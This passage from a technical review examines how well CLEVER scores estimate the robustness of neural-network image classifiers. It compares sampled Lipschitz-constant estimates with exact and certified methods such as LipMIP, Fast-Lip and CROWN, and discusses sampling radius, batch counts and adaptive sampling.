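Under the theorem, L over an open region is the largest norm in the generalised Jacobian anywhere in that region. For the margin of a ReLU network, L is the largest gradient norm among the linear pieces that the ball enters, because an average of several gradients can't have a larger norm than the largest of them. For the made-up margin with x₀ = 0 and R = 1, L is 4 and the guaranteed distance is 0.25, while the true minimum distortion is 0.625.

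Backpropagation can compute the wrong gradient exactly at a kink. The function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is always 1. But PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this can't happen if the network is in "general position", a condition that rules out coincidences such as these two ReLUs switching at the same point. Almost every choice of weights meets this condition. Random points also almost never land exactly on a kink. If one did, a wrong gradient could only raise the estimate of L and lower the score, because CLEVER keeps the largest gradient norm in each batch.

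### Computing L exactly

Each on/off pattern of a network's ReLUs can have its own gradient, and the number of patterns can double with every extra neuron. Scaman and Virmaux showed that computing L exactly is NP-hard for l2 changes. Jordan and Dimakis later showed that even a rough approximation is hard for l1 and l-infinity changes. They relate L to the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two connected, which is known to be hard to approximate.

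The result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a common conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT has no sub-exponential algorithm. Under this assumption, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true L, for any constant c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description and grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs and neurons. The result covers only deterministic algorithms and worst-case networks, so it doesn't prove that sampling must fail on a trained network. It implies that any fast deterministic method with a guarantee must be very loose on some networks.

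The team's own method, LipMIP, is exact but can take exponential time. It uses a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's input over the region.
2. Give each ReLU a variable that is 1 if its input is positive and 0 if it is negative, and write the network's forward pass as linear constraints.
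3. Write backpropagation as constraints too. At each ReLU, the backward signal passes through if the variable is 1 and becomes zero if it is 0.
4. Let a standard solver find the largest dual norm of the resulting gradient.

Earlier exact verifiers had encoded only the forward pass. LipMIP works for l1 and l-infinity changes because linear constraints can express their dual norms, so it cannot directly check the l2 scores that make up most of the evidence from 2018. A user can stop the solver early and still get a valid upper bound. On one set of small networks, the full computation averaged 60 seconds. Stopping once the solver's bounds were within 10% of each other took 51 seconds and overstated L by 9%. Stopping when they were within 100% took 15 seconds and overstated L by 70%.

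### What kinks do to the statistics

In an appendix to the original paper, Weng and colleagues analysed a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of U ReLU neurons. Each neuron switches on or off at a hyperplane, and U hyperplanes divide the input space into at most

M = C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

regions, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of U. Two inputs and three neurons give at most seven regions. The gradient is constant within each region, so its norm can take at most M different values. A deeper network also has a finite number of on/off patterns, and hence finitely many gradient norms.

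This removes the theoretical justification for the reverse Weibull fit. Let v be the share of the ball in which the gradient norm equals L. For any threshold below L, the chance that none of the n sampled gradient norms in a batch exceeds it is at most (1 − v)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. For a threshold of L or more, the chance is 1. Rescaling cannot produce a limit strictly between 0 and 1, so the maximum has no non-degenerate limit distribution and the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem doesn't apply. Weng and colleagues used their result only to illustrate how gradient norms are distributed, and did not draw this conclusion.

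For the made-up margin with R = 1, the gradient norm is 4 on a quarter of the interval. All 500 batch maxima will be 4, which is correct and leaves no curve to fit. A large network has so many linear pieces that its batch maxima can look continuous and pass a goodness-of-fit test. But the fitted curve describes only the pieces that the sample reached. The slope of a steeper piece elsewhere in the ball need not be close to theirs, so the fit cannot predict it.

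The probability that N independent points all miss a region filling a share v of the ball is

(1 − v)^N ≈ exp(−vN).

With N = 512,000, the chance that no sampled point lands in a given region is 0.6% if the region fills a hundred-thousandth of the ball, about 60% if it fills a millionth, and about 95% if it fills a ten-millionth. A single point in the steepest region is enough to make the score a valid lower bound, because the fitted upper end then can't be below L. If no point lands there, the score is too high unless the fit happens to make up the difference.

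Regions this small are easy to create. Suppose the slope is steepest only where twenty particular neurons are all on, and each is on in half the ball, independently of the others. Then v is 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth. Sampling may still do fairly well, because pieces with 18 or 19 of those neurons on could be almost as steep and are much more common.

Random sampling can also miss a steep region created by a single neuron, as in the earlier example of a margin with one ReLU. With 150,528 inputs and R = 5, the region beyond the neuron's kink fills only a millionth of the ball even if the kink is 0.06 from x₀. That distance is well below the average of 0.212 that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to reach the second-ranked class on ResNet-50.

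### Errors measured with LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis trained 20 networks to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, each with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons. For each network, they computed L in 20 randomly centred l-infinity balls of radius 0.1. They also trained 20 networks with ten inputs on synthetic data and computed L over the whole unit cube. CLEVER used its usual 512,000 gradients. The table gives the average errors in L and running times for the digit networks.

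| Method | Result | Error, digits | Error, synthetic | Time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled norms | Lower bound on L | −42% | −33% | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | +28% | 21 s |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0% | 0% | 69 s |
| LipLP | Upper bound on L | +39% | +362% | 0.2 s |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound on L | +63% | +388% | 0.002 s |
| LipSDP | Upper bound on L | +114% | +39% | 21 s |
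| Product of layer norms | Upper bound on L | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 s |

On the digit networks, CLEVER's estimates of L were too low on average, which overstates robustness. An estimate 37% below L makes the score 59% higher than the theorem allows, unless the cap R lowers it. CLEVER used 512 times as many gradients as the simple sampling method and also fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, but came only five percentage points closer to L.

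On the synthetic data, L was instead overestimated by 28% on average, which makes the score 22% too low. This error is safe because it doesn't overstate robustness. No sampled gradient norm can exceed L, so the excess must come from the fit. The same extrapolation fell far short of L on the other set of networks, so no fixed correction would work for both.

For l1 changes, CLEVER underestimated the Lipschitz constant L by 13% on networks with random weights. On a digit network, its estimate was 38% too low at a radius of 0.1 and 27% too low at 0.2. For the synthetic data, the published results list an error of 0% for CLEVER and 4.18% for LipMIP, the exact method. These two entries look swapped, since the running times are also the wrong way round. CLEVER therefore probably overestimated L by about 4%.

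These networks are tiny, and the balls were centred on random points instead of real digits, where the gradients may behave differently. Still, the results measure the error in L directly, which the 2018 attacks could not do.

### A check that allows for rounding errors

LipMIP is exact in theory, but its solver uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) introduces lipDT, a method that also accounts for rounding. It encloses the Clarke gradient over a box in intervals, rounding each interval outwards. It then discards boxes that can't contain the steepest slope and bisects the rest until the upper and lower limits on L nearly meet. Each bisection cuts a box in every dimension, producing 2ⁿ new boxes for n inputs, so the method is practical only up to about ten inputs unless it needs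 no bisection.

The first test used a random network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, and a box of radius 10⁻⁷ around the point where the two kinks cross. The true L was 0.323. CLEVER returned 0.282, which is 13% too low and would make a score 15% too high. LipMIP and Fast-Lip both returned 0.041, which is 87% too low, although in exact arithmetic neither can underestimate L.

Calculated from the published weights, the l1 norm of the gradient is 0.323 where only the first neuron is on, 0.282 where only the second is on, 0.041 where both are on, and 0 where neither is. CLEVER returned the second-largest of these values. The likely cause is rounding. Near this box, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 5 × 10⁻⁷ apart, more than twice the width of the box, so the sampled points may all have rounded to the same input. Bad luck in sampling can't explain the result, because the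 region with the largest norm fills about 1.4% of the box and a thousand random points should land in it about 14 times. With larger boxes, the estimates from CLEVER and LipMIP reached the true value.

In another test, with a radius of 0.001 on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, CLEVER was correct to within 0.00003%. This was an easy case. lipDT found L without any bisection, which suggests that the gradient was constant because no neuron switched on or off anywhere in the ball.

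Zhou and colleagues also studied networks with one input, which they trained to fit a curve through 11 data points between −5 and 5. The hidden layer had between 3 and 3,000 neurons. CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant was almost always slightly too low, with an average error of around −1%, which would raise a score by about 1%. But random points cover the interval thoroughly when there is only one input, so we can't expect such a small error for images.

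In one case, CLEVER's estimate of L was about 52 times too high. It gave about 127 for the 3,000-neuron network after 251 passes through the training data, where lipDT computed the true value as 2.4456. CLEVER's estimates for that network were below 4 at every other stage of training. In a robustness score, an overestimate this large would give a valid but nearly useless bound, 52 times smaller than necessary.

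The fit must again be responsible, because no sampled slope could have been close to 127. A plausible explanation is that most batches hit the same steep pieces, so the batch maxima were almost identical. Reverse Weibull curves with very different upper endpoints can then fit nearly equally well, and the optimiser may have returned a bad one. Because training is itself random, Zhou and colleagues could not have ruled out a real jump in L without an exact method.

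### Scores beside the exact minimum distortion

A user of CLEVER cares more about whether the score exceeds the minimum distortion than about the error in L. Reluplex, an exact verifier, can compute the minimum distortion for l-infinity changes, but on MNIST it is practical only for networks with fewer than 100 neurons. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which has the same first two authors as the CLEVER paper, compared CLEVER scores with the exact minimum distortion on such networks. It also introduced Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, which quickly compute certified lower bounds on the minimum distortion. The table shows l-infinity averages over 100 MNIST images with random target classes. The last column comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

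| Layers × neurons per layer | Fast-Lin certificate | CLEVER | Exact minimum | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.0309 | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 × 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0708 | – | 0.1291 |
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0717 | – | 0.1484 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | – | 0.1303 |

On the two small networks, the average CLEVER score was 55% and 56% of the exact minimum distortion. This is the best direct evidence that CLEVER can give sensible lower bounds. It is compatible with the large underestimates of L found with LipMIP, because the theorem's guaranteed bound may be so far below the minimum distortion that the score stays below it even when L is underestimated by that much. However, the comparison uses only averages, which can hide individual scores above the minimum distortion.

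CLEVER's average score was sometimes lower than a proven robustness bound. For l2 changes on the two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, CLEVER averaged 0.843, while a computationally intensive certificate based on linear programming averaged 0.918.

For the networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, nobody could compute the exact minimum distortion. As depth grows from two layers to four, the Fast-Lin certificate falls by almost three-quarters, while the CLEVER score and the attack distortion stay roughly level. The attack results suggest that most of the fall comes from looser certificates, not from less robust networks. But for the four-layer network, the average minimum distortion could be anywhere between 0.008 and 0.130. The CLEVER average of 0.079 is near the middle of this range, so it could be too high or too low.

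### Certified upper bounds on L

Fast-Lip replaces CLEVER's sampled maximum with a proven upper bound on L. It first computes the range of each neuron's input over the ball, which shows whether the neuron is always on, always off or uncertain. For each component of the gradient, it then chooses the states of the uncertain neurons that make that component as large as possible. The norm of these worst-case components is an upper bound on L.

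Fast-Lip's bound is loose because it bounds each component of the gradient separately, and the components may reach their largest values in different neuron states. Suppose a network has two inputs and two uncertain neurons, which add (3, −1) and (−2, 2) to the gradient when they are on. The possible gradients are (0, 0), (3, −1), (−2, 2) and (1, 1), so the largest l1 norm is 4. Fast-Lip adds 3, which is reached with only the first neuron on, to 2, which is reached with only the second on, and gets 5. In deeper networks, this excess builds up across layers.

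Even so, Fast-Lip was about 10,000 times as fast as CLEVER in the LipMIP tests on digits. It overestimated the Lipschitz constant by 63%, which shrinks the guaranteed distance by 39%, but the guarantee still holds. LipLP gives a somewhat tighter bound than Fast-Lip. It takes LipMIP's program and lets the on/off variables be fractions between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier to solve.

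LipSDP instead uses semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices, and relies on the slope of a ReLU between any two points being between 0 and 1. It bounds the l2 constant over all inputs, not just those in a ball. To compare its result with the others, Jordan and Dimakis had to multiply it by the square root of the number of input dimensions. That factor is 28 for MNIST and about 3.2 for the synthetic data, which may partly explain why LipSDP did better on the synthetic data. They also found that the bounds from the faster methods moved further from the true L as training went on.

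More recent compositional methods, such as Xu and Sivaranjani's, work through a network one layer at a time instead of solving a single large problem.

A certificate can be computed without L. Fast-Lin encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, combines them into a linear lower bound on the margin, and searches for the largest ball in which that bound stays positive. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) improved on this with CROWN, which chooses the lower line separately for each neuron and also handles tanh, sigmoid and other activations. Its certificates were 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's on the larger ReLU networks.

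On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average l2 certificate was 0.0041 from Fast-Lip, 0.059 from Fast-Lin and 0.075 from CROWN. CROWN took about 22 seconds per image on a single processor core. Fast-Lip, which bounds L first, gave a certificate about 18 times smaller than CROWN, which bounds the margin directly. Fast-Lip's certificate is calculated as if the margin fell at its steepest possible rate all the way from x₀, while the linear bounds in Fast-Lin and CROWN account for the direction in which it falls.

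## The choice of sampling radius for each input

Any value of L, certified or estimated, applies to a particular ball around the input, whose radius R the user has to choose. R affects the score min(g(x₀)/L, R) both by setting the region in which CLEVER looks for large gradients and by capping the score. Even with the exact L, a poor choice of R can make the score much smaller than necessary.

### One radius for every input

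As R increases, L grows or stays the same, because a larger ball contains everything in a smaller one. Weng and colleagues illustrate this with a small ReLU network, where the larger of two balls around the same input overlaps more of the network's linear regions. g(x₀)/L therefore falls or stays the same as the cap, R, rises. If L(R) is the constant for the ball of radius R, the score is highest where the two are equal, at R = g(x₀)/L(R).

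In the earlier example, g(x) = 1 − x − x|x| and x₀ = 0, so L(R) = 1 + 2R, and g(x₀)/L(R) equals R at R = 0.5. The table calls this input A. Input B has the margin 21 − x − x|x|, which is just as steep but much larger at x₀, so its best radius is 3.

| R | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 1.91 |
| Minimum distortion | 0.62 | 4.11 |

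No single R suits both inputs. With R = 0.5, A gets its best score, but the cap limits B's score to a sixth of what the theorem could guarantee, so the two inputs look equally robust. With R = 3, B gets its best score, but A's score falls to less than a third of its best.

In a ReLU network, L grows in jumps as R increases, so g(x₀)/L and R may not be equal at any radius. The earlier margin 1 − max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 0.5) has L = 1 for any R up to 0.5 and L = 4 beyond that. The best radius is 0.5, which gives a guarantee of 0.5, twice the 0.25 that R = 1 gave.

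### Searching for the best radius

The best radius always lies between R and g(x₀)/L(R), so computing L at one radius is enough to bracket it. The ball was too large if g(x₀)/L(R) is smaller than R, and too small if it is larger. For input A, R = 1 gives g(x₀)/L(R) = 0.33, so the best radius is between 0.33 and 1. The midpoint, 0.67, gives 0.43, so the best radius is between 0.43 and 0.67. The midpoint of that range, 0.55, gives 0.48. After three calculations, the user has a guarantee of 0.48 and knows that the best possible guarantee is at most 0.55.

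L can't be smaller than the gradient norm at x₀, so no radius can give a guarantee above the margin divided by that norm. This upper limit for the search is 1 for input A.

Another approach is to try a fixed list of radii. The program *task lipschitz* handles one input at a time, computing the gradient at the input and a bound on L at each radius in a list. The user can then take the largest value of min(g(x₀)/L, R). With the exact L, a list that halves the radius at each step gives at least half of the best guarantee, provided the list covers the right range. This is because one of its radii must lie between half the best radius and the best radius, and the score there is the radius itself.

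The search is sound if every L in it is a true upper bound, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's search. These bounds make the choice of R more important, because they tend to get looser as the ball grows. Xu and Sivaranjani computed such bounds for a random 30-layer network with five inputs, at radii from 5 down to 1/3125. Their bounds fell by many orders of magnitude as the ball shrank, and in the smallest balls the two more accurate versions of their method came close to the gradient norm at the centre, 0.0015. The product of the layer norms, which ignores the ball, was about 30 billion. The bound from the more accurate of the two versions dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and the bound from the faster one only at 1/125, so at least part of the faster version's excess between those radii was due to looseness rather than real steepness.

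### Searching with an estimate of L

Searching for the radius that gives the highest score tends to select radii where CLEVER underestimates L. Suppose the margin is 1 and the true L is 2 at eight different radii between 0.7 and 1, so the correct guarantee is 0.5 at each. Suppose also that the errors in the eight estimates of L are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10%. The lowest estimate will be about 14% too low on average, which gives a score of about 0.58, or 17% too high.

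Systematic errors can be more serious. In high dimensions almost all random points lie near the surface of the ball, so CLEVER's estimate of L can fall as R grows, even though L itself can't. Suppose the margin starts at 1, falls at a rate of 4 in every direction up to a distance of 0.5, and then changes at a rate of only 0.1. The margin reaches zero at 0.25, which is the minimum distortion. With R = 0.5, sampling finds the slope of 4 and the score is 0.25. With R = 5 and 784 inputs, the steep part fills one part in 10⁷⁸⁴ of the ball, so in practice every sampled gradient norm is 0.1 and the score is capped at R, or 5. Choosing the radius with the higher score would therefore overstate the minimum distortion by a factor of 20.

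This error is easy to catch by comparing the estimates at different radii. A point sampled in a small ball also lies in every larger ball around the same input, so the largest gradient norm found in the small ball is a lower bound on L for the larger ones too. Applying that bound at R = 5 would raise the estimate to at least 4 and bring the score back to 0.25.

Picking R with one set of samples and computing the score with a fresh set corrects the bias from choosing among noisy estimates. It doesn't help if CLEVER underestimates L at every radius. It is also slow. At the 2018 settings, one run on ResNet-50 took about 42 minutes per image and target class, so trying eight radii would take more than five hours.

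Weng and colleagues did not vary R. They advise users to double the number of batches until the score stops changing much, but give no similar procedure for the radius.

### R = 5 and the range of valid images

The 2018 tests used R = 5 for the l2 scores, which averaged between 0.134 and 0.617 on ImageNet, so the radius was 8 to 37 times the average score. With the exact L, a ball that large would have made the scores lower than necessary. Even so, some Inception-v3 scores exceeded the attack distortions.

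R = 5 makes little sense in l-infinity. Pixel values span a range of 1, so no two valid images are more than 1 apart, and the ball contains every valid image. The "local" constant is then at least as large as the constant over all valid images, and the cap of 5 can never matter. Each pixel also varies over an interval of length 10, of which only a tenth is valid. A random point in the ball is therefore a valid MNIST image with probability 10⁻⁷⁸⁴, so CLEVER would compute all its gradients at inputs that aren't images.

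The public code (Weng and Zhang, 2018, *estimate_gradient_norm.py*) clips every sampled pixel to between −0.5 and 0.5, the range its networks use. This is legitimate if the attacker must also produce a valid image. The valid part of the ball is convex, so the theorem holds there, and L can be no larger there than in the whole ball. Clipping makes the sample uneven, though. About half of the random changes to a black pixel would make it darker than black, and clipping resets those to black.

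The code doesn't use R = 5 either. It draws l2 samples at distances of up to about 3, l1 samples at up to about 30 and l-infinity samples within 0.1, and a comment lists an adjustable radius as future work. The 2018 tables may come from a different version of the code, because they include an average l2 score of 3.312, for bounded ReLU on MNIST, which is impossible if R is 3 and the cap applies.

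But Weng and Zhang's code in *clever.py* doesn't cap the score at R. It only divides the margin by the estimate of L. If all the gradients are zero, as with Goodfellow's staircase function, the code divides by zero instead of returning R. In less extreme cases, the score can exceed R, the radius of the region CLEVER searched, and the theorem then gives no guarantee even if the estimate of L is perfect.

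The default settings can cause this problem in l-infinity. Unless the user selects another norm, *estimate_gradient_norm.py* samples from the l2 ball and uses the same points for all three scores. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by r produces an l2 change of 28r, so an l2 ball of radius 3 fully contains l-infinity balls only up to radius 0.107. The largest such radius is 0.054 for CIFAR-10 and 0.008 for ImageNet images with 150,528 values.

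The l-infinity averages from 2018 are all below these limits except the three for bounded ReLU on MNIST, which are 0.117, 0.187 and 0.257. If the default settings produced them, a correct cap would reduce all three to at most 0.107. With an l2 radius of 5, the limit would be 0.179, and two of the three would still exceed it.

### Certified constants beside attack failure rates

Xu and Sivaranjani tested how local constants relate to robustness at different radii. They trained two MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They trained one normally and the other with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels. Both classified at least 98% of the test images correctly.

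The pair used eight l2 radii, from 1/2 down to 1/256. At each radius they computed certified upper bounds on L around 20 randomly chosen points. They also attacked each network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly follows the gradient while keeping the change within the ball, and recorded how often the network misclassified test images. At all eight radii, the regularised network had the lower average bound on L and misclassified fewer images under attack.

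The eight results amount to a single comparison between two networks. The regularised network's lower L is also close to what it was trained for, since the penalty acts on the derivatives that determine L. L alone doesn't measure robustness, because rescaling the class scores changes L and the margins by the same factor. Halving L is evidence of robustness only if the margins shrink by less than half.

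Their certificates do take the margin into account. For each test point in the regularised network, they divided the margin by √2 times the bound on L at each of the eight radii. The factor of √2 is needed because the bound covers the whole vector of class scores. A bound computed for one ball holds in every smaller ball, so the result is a valid certificate whenever it is no larger than the radius used. The average certified distance was 6.14 times the distance given by a single global bound of 236, which shows how much a local constant can increase the certified distance when the radius suits the input. Certificates for both networks would have been a better comparison of their robustness than L alone.

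### Comparing the scores of two models

The choice of R can change which of two models looks more robust, even if L is exact. Suppose one model's margin is that of input A, and the other's starts at 1 and falls at a constant rate of 4. Their minimum distortions are 0.62 and 0.25, respectively. With R = 0.1, both models score 0.1. With R = 0.5, the first scores 0.5 and the second 0.25. With R = 5, the first scores only 0.09 and the second still scores 0.25, because the ball includes steep regions far from the first model's decision boundary. Using the same R for both models doesn't prevent this, although using different values without saying so is worse. With exact or certified constants, searching for the best R for each input avoids the problem.

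If the question is whether a model is robust to changes of size epsilon, R should equal epsilon. A score of epsilon then proves that the model is robust to those changes, provided L is correct. If the score is lower, changing the radius won't produce a proof from this theorem, because a smaller R caps the score below epsilon and a larger R cannot lower L.

Distances also depend on how the model scales its inputs. A score of 0.1 for pixels between 0 and 1 becomes 25.5 for pixels between 0 and 255, and R = 5 on the second scale is only about 0.02 on the first. Many image pipelines divide each colour channel by its standard deviation, which makes distances four times as large if the standard deviation is a quarter of the pixel range. l2 distances also grow with image size. Changing every value by 0.001 gives a distance of 0.39 for a 224 × 224 colour image and 0.52 for a 299 × 299 one. A published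 score should therefore come with its norm, R, pixel range and image size, and epsilon should be on the same scale.

Averages can hide the effect of R. By default, Weng and Zhang report the mean score over all images, with the minimum as an option. Suppose 90 out of 100 images score 0.1 and the other 10 reach the cap. For the same model, the mean is 0.19 with R = 1 and 0.59 with R = 5. Without a cap, a single image with an estimated L close to zero can outweigh all the others. The median is 0.1 in each case. Reporting the median and the share of images at the cap would show how many of the scores depend on the choice of R.

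## Uniform and adaptive sampling of gradients

For a given radius R, the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant L depends on where in the ball the sampled points fall. With hundreds of input dimensions, uniform sampling puts nearly all the points close to the ball's edge.

### Where uniform samples land

The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius under any norm, so the fraction of a ball of radius R that lies within distance s of its centre is (s/R)^d. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and 0.99⁷⁸⁴ is about 0.0004, so about 99.96% of uniform samples fall in the outer 1% of the radius. With R = 5 and 512,000 samples, only about 190 samples are closer than 4.95 to the image, and the closest is typically 4.92 away. For an ImageNet image, the closest is typically 4.9996 away.

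The Carlini-Wagner attack changed the undefended MNIST network's prediction at an average distance of 2.0 with random targets. The chance that a uniform sample lands within 2 of the image is about 10⁻³¹², so CLEVER divides the margin at the image by slopes measured more than twice as far away as the adversarial examples. The score is too high if the margin is steepest near the image. It can still be a valid lower bound if the margin is steepest near the edge of the sampling ball, though a smaller R might give a better one.

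Missing the centre does less harm when a steep region extends outwards. A first-layer neuron's kink is a flat surface that crosses the whole ball, so if it passes through the image, half of the samples fall on each side. But uniform sampling misses steep regions that are enclosed near the image, such as those between two kinks that are close together.

The norm of the gradient at the image itself can't exceed L, so it could serve as a minimum for the estimate of L. The sampler in the public code, *estimate_gradient_norm.py*, computes and prints this norm but leaves it out of the batch maxima. Using it as a minimum would require no extra gradient computation and would lower some scores that are too high.

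### How the software draws its points

Weng and colleagues specify uniform sampling, but their code doesn't sample uniformly for l2. According to its comments, it generates random points at a distance of about 1 from the image and multiplies each distance by a random number between 0 and 3. All distances up to 3 are then about equally likely, so roughly two-thirds of the points are within a distance of 2, even before the code clips pixels to the valid range. This doesn't invalidate the reverse Weibull fit, which requires independent draws from the same distribution but doesn't require that distribution to be uniform.

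Spreading out the distances doesn't improve the coverage of directions. In 784 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a random point at distance 2 from the image is typically about 2.8 from an adversarial example that is also at distance 2. The samples can land in a steep region that surrounds the image, but they will probably miss a small one off to one side. For l-infinity sampling, the code doesn't rescale the points, so they still crowd near the edge of the ball.

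The code draws new points for every batch, so the batches are independent, as the fit assumes. It keeps the points in shared memory only to pass them between processes.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox may work differently. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, describe it as an open-source Python library for attacking and defending models built with TensorFlow, PyTorch and other frameworks. Its CLEVER functions have a `pool_factor` setting, which the *art.metrics* documentation describes as the factor for creating a pool of random samples. The pool is ten times the batch size by default, or 10,240 points for batches of 1,024.

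If the toolbox picks each batch at random from this pool, as the description suggests, 500 batches contain 512,000 draws but at most 10,240 different points. The point with the largest gradient norm in the pool would appear in about a tenth of the batches, so about 50 of the 500 batch maxima would equal that norm. The 500 maxima would take only about 40 different values.

Batches drawn from the same pool are not independent draws from the ball. Their maxima can't exceed the largest gradient norm in the pool, so more batches give a more accurate picture of the pool but no more information about L. The score could stabilize only because the batches have covered the whole pool.

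Users can reduce the overlap by raising `pool_factor`, but a larger pool needs more memory. At four bytes per value, a pool of 512,000 points takes about 1.6 GB for MNIST and 308 GB for ImageNet. Running the function several times and comparing the scores is easier, as long as each run creates a new pool.

The toolbox also uses only one starting value for the shape parameter when fitting, 1 by default. Weng and Zhang found that the fit can go wrong if the starting value is too far from the true one, so their code tries seven values between 0.1 and 100 and keeps the fit with the highest p-value. If no fit has a p-value of at least 0.001, the code uses the largest sampled gradient norm as the estimate of L.

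### Fifty batches or five hundred

Weng and colleagues computed l2 scores with 50, 100, 250 and 500 batches. On the three ImageNet networks, 50 or 100 batches were usually enough for what they considered a reasonably accurate score. The scores of most MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks barely changed with more batches. But more batches improved the estimate for the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, although even with 500, its average scores were still above the average attack distortions.

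A change in the score is a useful warning, but a stable score can still be too high. For Inception-v3, 100 batches were enough in most cases, yet up to a quarter of the scores exceeded the distance at which an attack succeeded.

One reason is that the comparison detects only steep regions in a narrow range of sizes. Fifty batches contain 51,200 points and 500 contain 512,000. If a region fills five millionths of the ball, the smaller sample has a 23% chance of including a point in it and the larger one has a 92% chance, so the score will probably change. A much bigger region would already show up in 50 batches. If a region fills a hundred-millionth of the ball, 500 batches miss it 99.5% of the time, and the score stays the same.

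Another reason is that extra batches don't change the distribution of the maxima. Each maximum still comes from 1,024 points, so adding batches mainly reduces the random error of the fit. The fitted upper end settles at a value that may not be L.

Changing the number of points per batch is a better test, because the upper end of a true reverse Weibull distribution stays the same as the batches grow. Users can do this without computing new gradients by pairing up the 500 batches, keeping the larger maximum from each pair, and refitting the curve to the resulting 250 maxima, each from 2,048 points. If the estimate of L rises by more than its random error, the original batches were too small. The test still can't detect a region that none of the points reached.

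The public code makes scores look more stable in two ways. Its option for using fewer batches takes the first batches of a longer run, so a score from 250 batches shares all of them with a score from 500. If the team used this option for its comparison, some of the agreement was automatic. The default fit also includes a small penalty to stop the optimiser from diverging. The penalty favours an upper end close to the sampled maxima, which steadies the score but also raises it if L is much larger than those maxima.

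### How many points a guarantee would need

Suppose the gradient of the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance. To be sure of measuring L to within η, we need a sampled point within r = η/K of the steepest place. The points that close to it fill at most a share (r/R)^d of the ball. If we want to hit this region with probability 1 − α, the number of uniform samples must be at least about

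N = ln(1/α) · (R/r)^d.

This number grows exponentially with the dimension d. The table gives N for a 95% chance of success when r is half of R, which is a very generous tolerance.

| Inputs | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 96 |
| 10 | about 3,100 |
| 20 | about 3.1 million |
| 784 | about 3 × 10²³⁶ |

CLEVER's 512,000 points are enough for at most 17 input dimensions. Arranging the points in a careful grid doesn't avoid the problem. For every place in a d-dimensional ball of radius R to be within r of a sampled point, balls of radius r around the points must cover the whole ball, which takes at least (R/r)^d of them.

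Choosing each point based on earlier ones doesn't help in the worst case either. If the gradient is the same everywhere except in one small region, the earlier points don't show where that region is. For ReLU networks in general, no number of samples is enough, because the gradient jumps at each kink, so no finite K bounds how fast it changes.

These are worst cases, and the steepest region of a trained network may be much easier to find. The network's gradient may depend on only a few directions, or its slope may increase gradually towards that region. An adaptive method can use such patterns to choose where to sample next.

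### Sampling where gradients are large

In *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (September 2025), Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues tested this idea by comparing three ways of choosing sample points. All three estimate L as the largest sampled gradient norm, without a reverse Weibull fit.

Uniform sampling draws points from the whole domain. Even partitioning cuts every input's range into k parts, which produces k^d boxes, and draws the same number of points from each. Adaptive partitioning starts with a single box and repeats these steps:

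1. Compute a score for every box and select the box with the highest.
2. If the iteration number is a power of a chosen constant, such as 2, 4, 8 and so on, cut the selected box in half across its longest side.
3. Draw one random point from the selected box and compute the gradient there.
4. Update the largest gradient norm found so far.

The score in step 1 is an upper confidence bound, a rule from the study of gambling problems in which a player has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. For a box with n samples, it is

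m + c · s · √(ln(t + 1)/n),

where m is the largest gradient norm found in the box, s is the variance of the norms there, t is the iteration number and c controls how much to explore. A box with ten samples or fewer gets an infinite score, so the algorithm always tries new boxes.

In a made-up example with c = 10 and t = 1,020, one box has 1,000 samples, a largest norm of 10 and a variance of 1. Another has 20 samples, a largest norm of 8 and a variance of 2. Their scores are about 10.8 and 19.8, so the algorithm samples the second box next. Although that box's largest norm so far is smaller, its true maximum is much more uncertain.

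The main comparison used 30 ReLU networks of each depth, all with seven inputs. They were trained on synthetic data in which points inside three random spheres had values around −1 and all others had values around 1. Each method could compute 60,000 gradients. Dividing the sampling region evenly into 128 boxes did about as well as uniform sampling, and in a separate test on one network, the number of boxes made little difference. The similar results make sense because uniform sampling already puts about 469 points in each of the 128 boxes, give or take 22. Adaptive partitioning had smaller errors than both.

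On MNIST, the advantage mostly disappeared. Nazarov and colleagues trained five networks to tell 1s from 7s and compared the uniform and adaptive estimates with LipMIP, the exact method. They ran each method five times and kept the best result. LipMIP ran out of time on the last two networks, so the table gives the estimates of L instead of the errors.

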